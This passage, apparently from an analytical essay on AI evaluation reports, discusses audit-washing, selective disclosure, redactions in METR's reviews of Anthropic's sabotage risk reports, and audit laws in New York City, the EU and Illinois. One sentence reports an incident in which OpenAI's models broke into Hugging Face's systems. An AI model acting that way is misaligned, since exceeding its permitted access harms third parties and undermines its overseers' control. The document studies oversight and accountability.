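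The article only partly supports the claim that Staufer and colleagues cite it for. It is an essay based on examples and earlier scholarship, it is more about algorithms than evaluation reports, and it doesn't test what readers believe. Its discussion of overload supports the claim about obscure reporting. It gives much less support to the claim about selective reporting, since none of the ten limitations describes a developer that runs ten tests and publishes four. More disclosure would fix that problem, whereas Ananny and Crawford mainly argue that even full disclosure of an algorithm wouldn't be enough to govern it.

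Ananny and Crawford want critics to look not only inside a system but also "across" it, at the people and institutions around it. Audit cards fit this advice better than a longer list of scores would, because they record who chose the auditors, paid them and reviewed their work.

### Reports that produce comfort

In the 1980s and 1990s, Britain extended auditing from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much else. The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often can't check a large organization's work directly, so they check the internal systems that are supposed to control it. For example, an auditor might confirm that a hospital has and follows a complaints procedure, without learning whether patients get good care. Organizations learn to produce records that auditors can check.

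Power argues that auditing mainly produces comfort. It's hard to know whether an audit worked, because a year without a scandal may be due to good auditing or good luck. When a scandal does break, people usually demand more auditing.

Applied to AI, Power's argument predicts reports that dwell on procedure. A report might say that the developer has a safety policy, completed every test the policy requires and had a committee approve the results. All of that could be true of a dangerous model. But Power's evidence is a history and interpretation of British institutions, which doesn't measure how much comfort audits produce or how often that comfort is misplaced. The experiment in Gujarat is also a reason not to take the argument too far, because plants there polluted less once their auditors had better incentives.

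Comfort also depends on the auditing profession's reputation. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), which cites Power's later work, describes professionalism, independence and trust in auditing as things that auditors and the people who rely on them build together through long interaction. AI evaluators have had only a few years to do this, but a reader who sees the word "audit" may still give them the trust that accountants have built up over generations.

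Companies can exploit that credit. Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu call this audit-washing, by analogy with greenwashing, in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022). They argue that an audit without clear standards can give false assurance that a company is following laws and norms, and may even help excuse the harm it was meant to prevent. They want anyone who requires an audit to settle who will conduct it, what it will cover and which criteria it will apply. Their paper is a policy analysis and doesn't show how common audit-washing is, but if they are right, readers will take a vague finding to cover more than the auditors examined. HireVue encouraged that reading of ORCAA's finding in its press release.

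Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, make a similar case and conclude that current approaches to AI auditing can be actively harmful. They think internal audits easily become "safety-washing". They prefer external audits, but only under credible standards, and they don't consider industry-written standards credible.

### Publishing more and informing less

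A developer could satisfy a clear standard and still leave its readers uninformed. In *The Uses and Abuses of Transparency*, Heald (2022) explains this with a distinction between nominal and effective transparency, taken from earlier work on public finances. Nominal transparency is apparent compliance with disclosure rules. Effective transparency also requires an audience that can get, understand and use the information.

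In Heald's graph, nominal and effective transparency rise together at first. Effective transparency then peaks and falls while nominal transparency keeps rising. Heald calls the gap between them the "transparency illusion".

The graph is a sketch with no data behind it, but a simple calculation shows how such a gap could open. Suppose a system card has K important details scattered over L pages, and a busy reader gets through C pages chosen at random, where C is no more than L. On average, the reader finds this many of the details:

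K × C/L

If the card has ten important details in 60 pages, a reader who can get through 60 pages will find all ten. If next year's card has 15 important details in 200 pages, the same reader, choosing 60 pages at random, will find 4.5 on average. The developer has disclosed 50% more important details, but the reader finds less than half as many as before. Few people read at random, and a good summary would help, but a developer that wants to steer readers away from a result also decides what goes in the summary.

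Heald's real example is the British government, which does well in international ratings of fiscal transparency. For more than 25 years, the Treasury said it paid private companies to build and run public facilities because this gave better value for money. Critics suspected it wanted to keep the debts out of the official figures. In May 2018, John Manzoni, the chief executive of the civil service, told a parliamentary committee that this had been the key motivation. Almost all of these contracts now appear on the balance sheet in the government's financial reports, but many are still missing from its budget totals and deficit figures, so a reader can get different impressions of the debt from two official documents.

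A government can score well on openness while obscuring something important. Heald warns that organizations learn what earns a good rating and become skilled at reporting in the approved way. The same could happen with completeness scores for AI evaluation reports, especially if customers or regulators reward high scores.

In *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability* (2007), the political scientist Jonathan Fox connects the quality of disclosed information to the accountability that follows. Fox calls transparency clear if it provides reliable information about how an institution performs and who is responsible for what. It is opaque if the information doesn't reveal how the institution behaves in practice, or turns out to be unreliable. Fox calls accountability soft if an institution has to answer for its actions, and hard if someone can also punish it or make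 it compensate the people it has harmed.

The system card in the invented case was opaque. Adding the 71% and the agreed rule would have made it clear, and a journalist could then have asked the developer why it released the model anyway. That would be soft accountability, because the developer could give a weak answer and carry on. Fox's distinctions separate two reforms that people easily confuse. A reporting standard can make information clearer, but hard accountability requires a court, regulator or customer with some power over the developer. The distinctions are conceptual and don't measure how often clear information leads to penalties.

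### Who will read critically?

Heald's effective transparency requires an able audience. In *Transparent to whom?*, Kemper and Kolkman (2019) argue that the audience also has to be critical. They draw on two and a half years of interviews, workplace observation and document study, covering eight cases in which government or analytics businesses used computer models.

One case was the 2050 Calculator, a British government model of energy use and emissions. Its developers published it as open source so that anyone could examine the details, but they noticed that very few people looked at the documentation. They also felt that people had become less inclined to challenge its results, apparently because the model's openness made it seem more credible.

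If the same thing happens with AI, a developer could gain trust by publishing a long system card that hardly anyone reads. But the evidence is slim, because it comes only from the impressions of one model's developers, and people may have stopped objecting for other reasons. A better test would show the same results to two groups, tell only one that the full documentation was public, and compare how many people in each group challenged the results.

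Expert readers can miss problems too, because they may not question methods they use themselves. Pensim2, a British model that simulates pensions, had several outside reviews, including one by the US Congressional Budget Office. The office was well qualified because it used the same kind of simulation, but Kemper and Kolkman thought this also made it unlikely to question whether such simulations were a good idea. AI evaluators may have a similar problem. An organization that builds multiple-choice biology tests can spot a badly written question, but may be slow to ask whether any multiple-choice test can measure laboratory skill.

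Even the people who work on a model may not understand all of it. A Pensim2 developer told the researchers that they knew how the model applied certain numbers but had "no idea" how anyone had arrived at them.

Even an audience with both skill and motive can miss a flaw in public software. In 2011, a programmer accidentally introduced a flaw, later named Heartbleed, into OpenSSL, free software that hundreds of thousands of web servers relied on for security. The code was public, and thousands of expert programmers worked with it. Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* recounts that it still took two and a half years for anyone to identify the problem. Everyone agreed on what the software was supposed to do, but there is often no such agreement about AI safety tests.

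Reported results do sometimes attract critics, as the private testing on Chatbot Arena and OpenAI's 99.9% score did. But several of the researchers who criticized the Arena testing worked for a rival developer, and OpenAI's score was in the headlines. A routine safety test in the middle of a system card may attract no critics.

### When disclosure changes behavior

Some defenders of disclosure accept much of this criticism. In *The Political Economy of Transparency*, Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) examined eight American laws that require organizations to publish information. Three of the researchers developed the work into a book, *Full Disclosure* (2007), in which they argue that more information is not always better and examine when it changes what people do.

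Transparency theory describes disclosure as a cycle between organizations and readers. A law makes an organization publish new information. Readers notice it, see that it matters to them and change their choices. The organization then notices the change, works out the reason and improves. The cycle can break at any step. It works best when the information becomes part of the routines both sides already use to make decisions.

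A simple example is Los Angeles County, where restaurants have had to display a grade of A, B or C in the window since 1997, based on an inspector's 100-point checklist. The grades fit into diners' routines much better than a system card fits into its readers' routines.

| What readers need | Restaurant grade | AI system card |
|---|---|---|
| Information they value | Diners want a clean kitchen and can't inspect it | An official may care about dangerous skills, while many customers care more about price |
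| The right time and place | In the window, as they decide where to eat | Often on launch day, too late to affect the release |
| A form they understand | One letter | Up to hundreds of pages, with tests that vary between developers |

Fung and colleagues judged the grades highly effective. They relied on a 2003 study by Jin and Leslie, which found that restaurants with high grades earned more, hygiene improved and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness. But Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader reanalyzed the hospital data in 2019 and attributed the drop in cases to a regional salmonella outbreak that had inflated the earlier figures. Diners may well have responded to the grades, but the grades are now much weaker evidence that disclosure protects people's health.

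Mortgage lending may be a better guide for AI, because borrowers didn't have to read the disclosures. A 1975 law, strengthened in 1989, requires American banks to report their mortgage lending by race, gender, income and neighborhood. Campaign groups used the figures to build public cases against particular banks and negotiate with them. Regulators also considered the figures when banks applied to merge, and researchers found that banks tended to improve their lending beforehand. In Fox's terms, the information was clear and the accountability was hard. It's difficult to say how much the figures would have achieved without the regulators' power over mergers.

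Disclosure of medical errors failed, and its problems resemble those of AI evaluation. In 1999, the US Institute of Medicine estimated that errors in hospitals killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, and some hospitals were ten times safer than others. Patients had good reason to want this information, but experts had trouble telling errors from other complications, few people witnessed the errors, and some records were kept in county courthouses. Most patients ignored hospital report cards and asked their doctors, families and friends instead. Similarly, AI developers hold most of the evidence about their models, and experts disagree about what counts as a worrying result.

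Fung and colleagues also distinguish having an effect from being effective. They illustrate this with nutrition labels, which American law requires in order to reduce heart disease, cancer and other chronic illnesses. If shoppers used the labels to pick cookies that were low in calories but high in saturated fat, the labels would change behavior without serving their purpose. Similarly, if every developer had to publish how often its model refuses dangerous requests, some customers might use the figures to find the model that refuses least.

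The eight laws compel disclosure and require information in a comparable form at regular intervals, two advantages that most AI reports lack. Even so, Fung and colleagues acknowledge that research on whether such laws work is uneven, and their ratings are partly a matter of judgment.

### Readers without time, skill or power

Neither the critics nor the defenders think publishing information is enough. They disagree about whether better disclosure can help readers who lack the time, skill or power to use a full report.

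For readers with little time, Fung and colleagues recommend simple formats, such as letter grades, with the underlying facts available to anyone who wants them. They admit that a grade leaves out detail and replaces the reader's judgment with an expert's. Grades work best when people broadly agree on what is good and trust whoever awards them. Most people agree that rodent droppings in a kitchen are bad, but there is no comparable agreement on how much skill at troubleshooting biology experiments makes a model too dangerous to release. An AI safety grade might therefore hide a dispute that readers need to know about.

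Readers who can't interpret a report themselves can rely on experts, as investors rely on analysts. This is the defenders' strongest argument for fuller reports, because experts can't interpret unpublished results. An official who can't use a 200-page system card may still benefit from it if a university group reads it and warns about a problem. Kemper and Kolkman would reply that few people are qualified to do such work and even fewer are willing. If so, funding independent readers might do more good than making reports longer.

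Lack of power is the hardest problem to solve with information. Defenders of transparency can point out that organizations sometimes improve before anyone reads their disclosures. American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before their first figures became public, and food companies introduced healthier products well before nutrition labels were compulsory. An AI developer that expects to have to publish a bad result might likewise fix the model first. But some manufacturers later reduced their reported pollution just by changing how they estimated it. These companies also feared that somebody would respond to the figures. If no customer, court or regulator will act on a bad result, a developer has little reason to fear publishing it.

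## What may rightly be withheld, and who should decide?

Some details of an audit should be withheld because they could help someone make a weapon or break into a company's systems, or because publishing them would spoil the test for the next model. But a developer can give the same reasons for hiding a bad result, and readers can't judge those reasons without seeing what was removed. They have to rely on whoever decides what to leave out, and on what that person tells them about it.

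### Good reasons to keep details private

The case for secrecy is clearest in biology. The Frontier Model Forum worries about information hazards, which are facts that would help someone cause harm, and attention hazards, where publicity alerts people to a dangerous possibility. It sorts the contents of a biology evaluation into reporting tiers according to who should see them.

| Who should see it | Examples |
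|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general methods, main findings, limitations |
| Trusted experts, agencies and other developers | Detailed accounts of how an attack might unfold, in-depth methods |
| The developer, and others who need it to reduce the risk | Ways to exploit a particular model, private test questions |

Some of this secrecy can be temporary. The Forum suggests that evaluators could share a vulnerability more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

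Many of the Forum's experts wanted evaluators to publish their elicitation methods, meaning how they had brought out a model's abilities, but too few agreed to put this in the public tier. The Forum suggests publishing a rough version instead, such as the number of hours the testers spent. Readers would then know how hard the testers tried without learning their techniques.

The Forum also lets disclosure depend on the results. If a model has a dangerous ability, researchers may choose to publish little more than the overall level of risk. This is selective reporting, though for a respectable reason. Some experts want more openness when a developer makes a rule-out claim, partly because an attacker should learn little of use from a test that found no dangerous ability.

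In the invented case, the developer might say that publishing the 71% would attract people who want help with dangerous experiments. That risk, if real, might justify withholding the figure, but it wouldn't justify misleading readers with the more reassuring 56% alone. The developer could have left out both figures, or told readers that it had withheld a result for safety reasons.

Test questions also need protection, because later models may train on them once they are public. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada warns that developers can also use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so evaluators may have to keep most of a test private. They can then check for such training by comparing a model's scores on the public and private questions. Suppose an evaluator publishes 40 randomly chosen questions from a test of 400, and a later model gets 90% of those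 right but only 70% of the other 360. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so the model was probably trained on the public questions or similar ones.

Trade secrets are harder to judge. A developer with a better way to train its models would lose some of its advantage if an audit report explained the method. But a developer can also call an embarrassing result a trade secret. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, consider algorithms that make decisions about people, such as job applicants. They argue that a company's secrecy claims should be open to challenge, because outsiders can't tell whether the company is sincere. They also point out that different audiences need different information, so a company might publish its error rates and show its code only to regulators.

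Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 10% of qualified men and 25% of qualified women. Publishing those two numbers would warn applicants and employers without letting a competitor copy the software. Under Cofone and Strandburg's proposal, a gap like this would create a presumption that the company has to disclose more, which it could try to rebut. Their argument is a legal one and doesn't measure how often companies misuse claims of secrecy.

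Audits also turn up personal information. Internal messages, for example, can mix safety discussions with private matters. Someone, often a lawyer, has to find and remove this information, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* counts that work among the costs of an outside review.

Auditors are short of time too. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Auditors in that position can reasonably leave minor details out of their reports, but they have less excuse for leaving out important ones, since McCaslin and colleagues found that many of the items in their standard take only a few sentences.

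### How can readers tell whether something important is missing?

The simplest tool is to mark each place where something was removed. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented test question about modifying a pathogen. It hides the pathogen and the genes involved but shows what the model had to produce. The sample answer includes a note that four steps of the procedure, about 600 words in all, have been removed. Readers also learn that the question was in the 54th percentile for difficulty. They can get a good idea of how demanding the test was without learning anything dangerous.

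A redaction mark shows readers that something is missing, but not whether the developer had a good reason to remove it. To judge the reason, they need someone who has seen the full version. Anthropic tried this in 2025 with a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage human work in ways that lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) said it had removed text that would make misuse more likely or reveal commercially sensitive information. METR (2025) received drafts with and without the redactions.

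Anthropic repeated the exercise in 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6. The public report had five redactions, each with a footnote giving the reason. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed them on four points:

- what kind of material Anthropic had removed, and how much
- whether METR agreed with the stated reasons
- whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's
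- whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report

Anthropic had labeled four of the redactions as protecting intellectual property. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property but was commercially sensitive. Anthropic made the fifth redaction for public safety, and METR would have added operational security as a reason. METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have put Anthropic at some disadvantage without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little disadvantage.

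This is much better than taking the developer's word for it. But METR assessed only the marked passages. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions in private, and METR didn't review whether each piece of that information belonged in the public report.

The same gap was larger in METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which METR thought didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic hadn't asked METR to comment on any specific redactions. But the report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey, and METR didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. A report with no marked redactions can therefore omit more evidence than a report with five.

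Seeing unpublished evidence still helped METR catch a mistake. Anthropic had written that none of the 16 staff members in its survey thought the model met a certain threshold. In private correspondence, METR learned that one of them had never directly answered the question. No redaction mark could have revealed this, because Anthropic hadn't removed anything. METR wrote a second version of its review, assuming Anthropic would correct the wording, but published both versions and recommended the original so readers could see what the problem had been.

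A developer can also give regulators more than it gives the public. Brundage and colleagues would send the full audit report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. Other employees and relevant government bodies could get a lightly redacted version, and the public would get a summary. In the invented case, this would have worked well if the official had received the evaluator's thirty-page report, but less well if the report had gone to another agency that had no time to read it. The public would also have to trust that someone had read it.

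Finally, an evaluator can tell readers whether the missing material affects its conclusions. This takes only a sentence and doesn't require showing readers anything sensitive, but they have to trust the evaluator's judgment about what matters.

### What could companies remove from METR's reports?

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) includes a statement of this kind. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of unpublished information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which of their non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report covering all four.

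The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor changes to correct errors or add information. But each company could redact or anonymize any non-public information about itself. METR states near the top of the report that, except where noted, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions".

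METR is unusually frank about the gaps in its disclosure of redactions. It mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgment. It removed some interesting details that supported its main claims and did not note their removal. METR also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. It sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. METR says it stands by its conclusions and wants clearer disclosure rules for future assessments.

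The statement also covers only METR's conclusions, and a reader may have a different question. An insurer, for example, might want to know which of the four companies is the riskiest. METR tried not to invite comparisons between them, so a detail that made little difference to its conclusions could matter a great deal to the insurer.

Each of METR's recent agreements gave the company a different kind of control. The terms for the Hugging Face investigation come from *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*.

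| METR's work in 2026 | What the company could do | What METR could still tell the public |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's February risk report | Redact sensitive information, or veto publication altogether | That it was reviewing the report |
| Frontier Risk Report | Redact its own non-public information, or leave without anyone knowing | Its conclusions about the companies that stayed |
| Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI | Redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the scope and terms | The scope and terms of the investigation |

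Anthropic made no redactions to METR's review and didn't use its veto. The veto would have been hard to use quietly, even if it sounds like the most severe of these powers. METR could say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report, so readers would have had a reason to ask why if no review had appeared.

The Frontier Risk Report had the opposite arrangement. No company could block the final text, but any of them could have left for any reason before approving the use of its non-public information, and METR would not have disclosed its departure. The lack of evidence that a fifth company left therefore doesn't show that none did.

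Readers lose useful information when companies can leave silently. Suppose 100 companies take part in assessments like this, and 20 of them have a serious problem. Ten of those 20 leave before the report comes out, and so do four of the other 80, perhaps because they are short of staff. If METR named the 14 that left, readers would know that each had a 71% chance of having a serious problem (10 out of 14). If the companies leave silently, readers can't tell them apart from companies that never took part, and so can't notice the silence that unraveling depends on.

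### Who should have the final say?

The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report on third-party assessments mainly describes what the Forum's member companies do or are considering, and doesn't set a rule. It says evaluators should be given "only the minimum information necessary", but doesn't discuss who should control redactions or the final text. Without a rule, the developer and evaluator have to settle these questions by contract, and the developer can refuse to sign a contract it doesn't like. An evaluator who has seen only the minimum may also be unable to tell whether the developer left out something important.

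Brundage and colleagues would limit the developer's influence. The developer could correct factual errors and respond to preliminary conclusions, and the auditor would keep a record of what the developer said. The developer could publish the summary that most people read, but the auditor would have to attest that it was fair. If the two disagreed about a redaction, they would go to arbitration, or to a standards body once a suitable one existed. An attestation requirement like this would have given METR some say over OpenAI's summary of METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol. That summary left out the terms of METR's contract.

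*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from September 2026, goes further and recommends that the evaluator write the public report and keep editorial control of it. The developer would see a draft and have a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The paper cites limits proposed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. A company could remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding just because it was unfavorable. The evaluator would tell readers whether any redaction was material to its conclusions.

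The paper is about embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators get much the same access as employees, usually by working in the developer's offices. METR's three-week test at Anthropic was the first, and the Hugging Face investigation was the second. Working onsite weakens some arguments for secrecy, because evaluators can see secrets with little risk of a leak if they use the company's laptops and leave their notes in the building. The paper's recommendation is nearly the reverse of the Forum's minimum: a developer should give evaluators whatever else they ask for unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with them.

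Employees may be less candid when evaluators work onsite, and evaluators who spend months with a company's staff may become reluctant to criticize them. The paper suggests having the evaluators' colleagues who work elsewhere review the findings periodically.

The weak point in Amodei's list is "commercially sensitive", because almost any bad safety result could cost a developer sales. In the invented case, the developer could truthfully have called the 71% commercially sensitive. The ban on removing unfavorable findings should protect the number, but someone has to decide which rule applies. If the developer decides, the right to redact isn't narrow. If the evaluator decides, it may give in to the developer to protect their relationship, as METR sometimes did.

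An arbitrator would help here, so the two proposals work better together. The evaluator would write the report, the developer could request certain kinds of redactions, and an arbitrator would settle any disputes. Arbitration could take weeks, but the evaluator could still publish the rest of the report on time, with the disputed passage marked.

### Would strict terms drive developers away?

Developers don't have to give evaluators access unless a law or an earlier commitment requires it. A company that can't stop an embarrassing report may refuse an assessment altogether, and then nobody outside learns anything. METR offered companies a silent exit partly because it depends on their cooperation. One reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

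*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* accepts that detailed reports may make developers less willing to take part, and that a right to block publication could encourage them. It still recommends guarantees that developers can't block an evaluator's findings.

Recent experience gives the objection only limited support. Four of the largest developers took part in the Frontier Risk Report without a right to approve it, although earlier agreements had required METR to submit some of its reports for approval. Amodei has since committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has promised independent evaluators employee-like access. But the four companies could have used the silent exit, and the two chief executives' promises are not signed contracts. All four were also already willing to work with METR, so their example is weak evidence of how companies that avoid outside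 evaluators would act.

Lenient terms may also leave the public no better informed than strict ones would. Suppose ten developers are considering an assessment, and four of them know they have a serious problem. If the terms are lenient, all ten take part and the four block publication, so the public sees six good reports. If the terms are strict, the four stay away and the public sees the same six reports. The lenient terms still do some good, because evaluators examine the four companies and tell them in private what to fix.

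If the four companies don't know about their problems, strict terms look better, because all ten might then agree to take part and the public would learn about all four problems. If the companies could block publication, they could find out about the problems first and then decide whether to let the public know.

The exit clause that *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes is a compromise between these options. It lets a developer block the findings but still requires someone to disclose the purpose and dates of the assessment. In the example, the public would then see six reports and four assessments with no published findings. Some developers might refuse even this because they would know that a blocked report looks bad, but those that accepted it could still keep their secrets.

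Voluntary review also lets developers choose when outsiders look. The paper warns that they may be more willing to arrange a one-off assessment when they expect a good result. Even a company that has accepted criticism before may not ask for more. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's oversight bodies, had the authority to request an outside review of its August 2026 risk report but hadn't done so. Nothing suggests that METR's criticism of the February report was the reason.

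## What do laws require audit reports to disclose?

A developer can refuse any contract term about what an evaluator may publish, but a law can require the same details from everyone. New York City has had such a law for AI audits the longest. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has made employers publish yearly bias audits of the automated tools they use to screen job candidates.

### What New York City's audits calculate

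The auditor compares how often a hiring tool selects people of different sexes and races. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%. The auditor divides each rate by the highest one to get an "impact ratio", which here is 1 for men and 0.8 for women. Federal regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, though it is only a rule of thumb. For tools that score candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median.

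The employer has to post a summary with these rates and ratios, the number of candidates whose sex or race was unknown, and the date it began using the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 complies as fully as one that publishes a ratio of 1.

The employer or the tool's vendor chooses the auditor and usually pays the fee, much as Gujarat's plants did under the old system. The city's rules exclude auditors who helped build the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor.

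### How a compliant audit can mislead

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. They put the results into a common format and checked each entry by hand. The law made some unfavorable results public, since 53% of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. But even an audit that follows the rules can give readers a poor idea of how a tool treats real candidates.

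One reason is that comparing how many people in each group score above the median can hide a disparity among the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a scored test, and 50 of each score above the median. The auditor correctly reports a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, then 16% of the men and 4% of the women get interviews. The ratio of these interview rates, which is what matters to the candidates, is 0.25.

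Missing data can also hide a difference. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the sex or race of some candidates, and in several these candidates far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. Suppose the tool selected s of the n candidates known to belong to a group, and x more candidates might belong to it. If all x did, the group's true selection rate would lie between these limits:

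s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x)

For example, suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9, and the sex of another 20 candidates is unknown. If all 20 were women, the tool selected between 45 and 65 of 120 women, and the ratio could be anywhere from 0.75 to 1.08.

Among published ratios with enough information for this calculation, 70% could have been below 0.8. This worst case assumes the missing candidates all belong to one group, which the researchers acknowledge is unlikely. When they assumed the missing candidates had the same mix of sexes and races as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. Both percentages include ratios that were already below 0.8 as published.

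The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can therefore post an audit that includes few or none of its own candidates, even if it sets a much higher cut-off score than the others. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of HireVue's tools that probably included results from the same analyses. Someone applying to JetBlue could easily assume that the numbers described JetBlue's own hiring.

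When there is too little real data, auditors can use test data instead, as they did in 16% of the reports. Some auditors made up candidates' scores with a random-number function. Such scores tend to look fair to every group, however the real tool behaves.

Some auditors and vendors still made sweeping claims. One auditor said tools had "passed" its standards even when it had no data on the sex or race of the vast majority of candidates. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by this firm in which a tool failed anything.

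### The employers that published nothing

Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report they cite, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, and such software often includes automated screening. Lucas Wright and colleagues had earlier studied 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit.

The employers that published no audit may not have broken the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment. Each employer decides whether its tool qualifies, and one whose managers have the final say can conclude that it has nothing to publish. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

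Dye's model of disclosure describes the same situation. An employer that publishes no audit may have no covered tool, or may have seen a bad result and then decided its tool wasn't covered. The published audits could therefore be an unusually favorable sample. In the 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues examined, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8.

Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by the city when they published their study in 2025. That December, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The fines are also small, at up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one.

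Outsiders have trouble finding the missing information because the city appears to keep no public collection of audits, and some employers replace last year's audit with the new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive and a rule requiring employers to keep old audits online.

### Rules for the most advanced models

Newer rules apply to the companies that build the most powerful general-purpose models. In the European Union, the AI Act is the binding law, and companies can sign a Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. Staufer and colleagues' survey of 21 governance frameworks included an earlier draft of the code.

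In the United States, California passed SB 53 and New York passed the RAISE Act in 2025. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the three laws are very similar, except that only Illinois requires an outside audit. In September 2026, six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI).

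| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it require an outside audit? | Outside tests of most covered models | No | Yes, every year | The companies promise one |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | Nobody has to | The developer | The company |
| Is the report public? | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce risk | Only the developer's summary of its own risk assessments | Yes, with redactions | No duty to publish |
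| Must it state the auditor's access and time? | Access and resources, to the EU's AI Office | Only how far outsiders were involved | The kind of information reviewed, but not the time | No |
| Must it state conflicts of interest? | Evaluators must be independent | No | Yes | No |
| Must it include unfavorable results? | Yes, to the AI Office | In summary | Material failures to comply | No public report needed |
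| Maximum penalty for a misleading statement | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation in New York | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | None |
| Is it in force? | Yes, with fines possible since August 2026 | California since January 2026, New York from January 2027 | From January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Signed, with auditors due by December 31, 2026 |

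The EU and Illinois require different kinds of external checks. Companies that sign the EU Code must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Exceptions include a model similar to one already shown to be safe. The company must describe the evaluators' access and resources to the AI Office, but the public may never see that description. It covers one of the details that Staufer and colleagues most often found missing.

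An Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own safety framework. This framework sets out how the developer will test its models and what it will do if one looks dangerous. The auditor doesn't have to test any models. A developer with an undemanding framework could get a good report by following it.

This kind of audit could still have caught the omission in the invented case. If the developer's framework had included the agreed rule that the model must score below 60% in every run, the auditor would have had a right to see the records showing the 71% score. Releasing the model as safe would then have been a material deviation, which the auditor would have had to describe and explain. But the audit is annual, so the official might not have read about the score until months after the release.

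### What an Illinois audit report must include

The auditor must name everyone who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, assess the developer's internal controls, and describe the methods they used and the kind of information they reviewed. Few of the reports that Staufer and colleagues graded included as much about the auditors' working conditions. But the auditor doesn't have to state how long the audit took, what the developer paid, or why the developer chose that firm.

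The Illinois General Assembly barred developers and auditors from having a financial interest in each other, and barred fees that depend on the audit's results. A developer can still replace an auditor whose report it dislikes, and the experiment in Gujarat suggests this may matter.

The developer must publish the report, with "appropriate redactions" and a high-level summary, within 30 days of receiving it. The law doesn't give the auditor editorial control over what the public sees, or require the auditor to approve the summary, which is the part most people will read.

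A developer may redact information only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Commercial sensitivity alone is not a permitted reason, so a developer would have trouble justifying the removal of a bad test score. The developer must also describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information.

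But no one outside the developer has to check those explanations. The developer sends the redacted report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, and if they ask for access, the law again allows redactions. The auditor is entitled to see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, but doesn't have to tell readers whether the redactions were fair. METR did tell readers whether they were fair when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report.

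### When is a misleading statement illegal?

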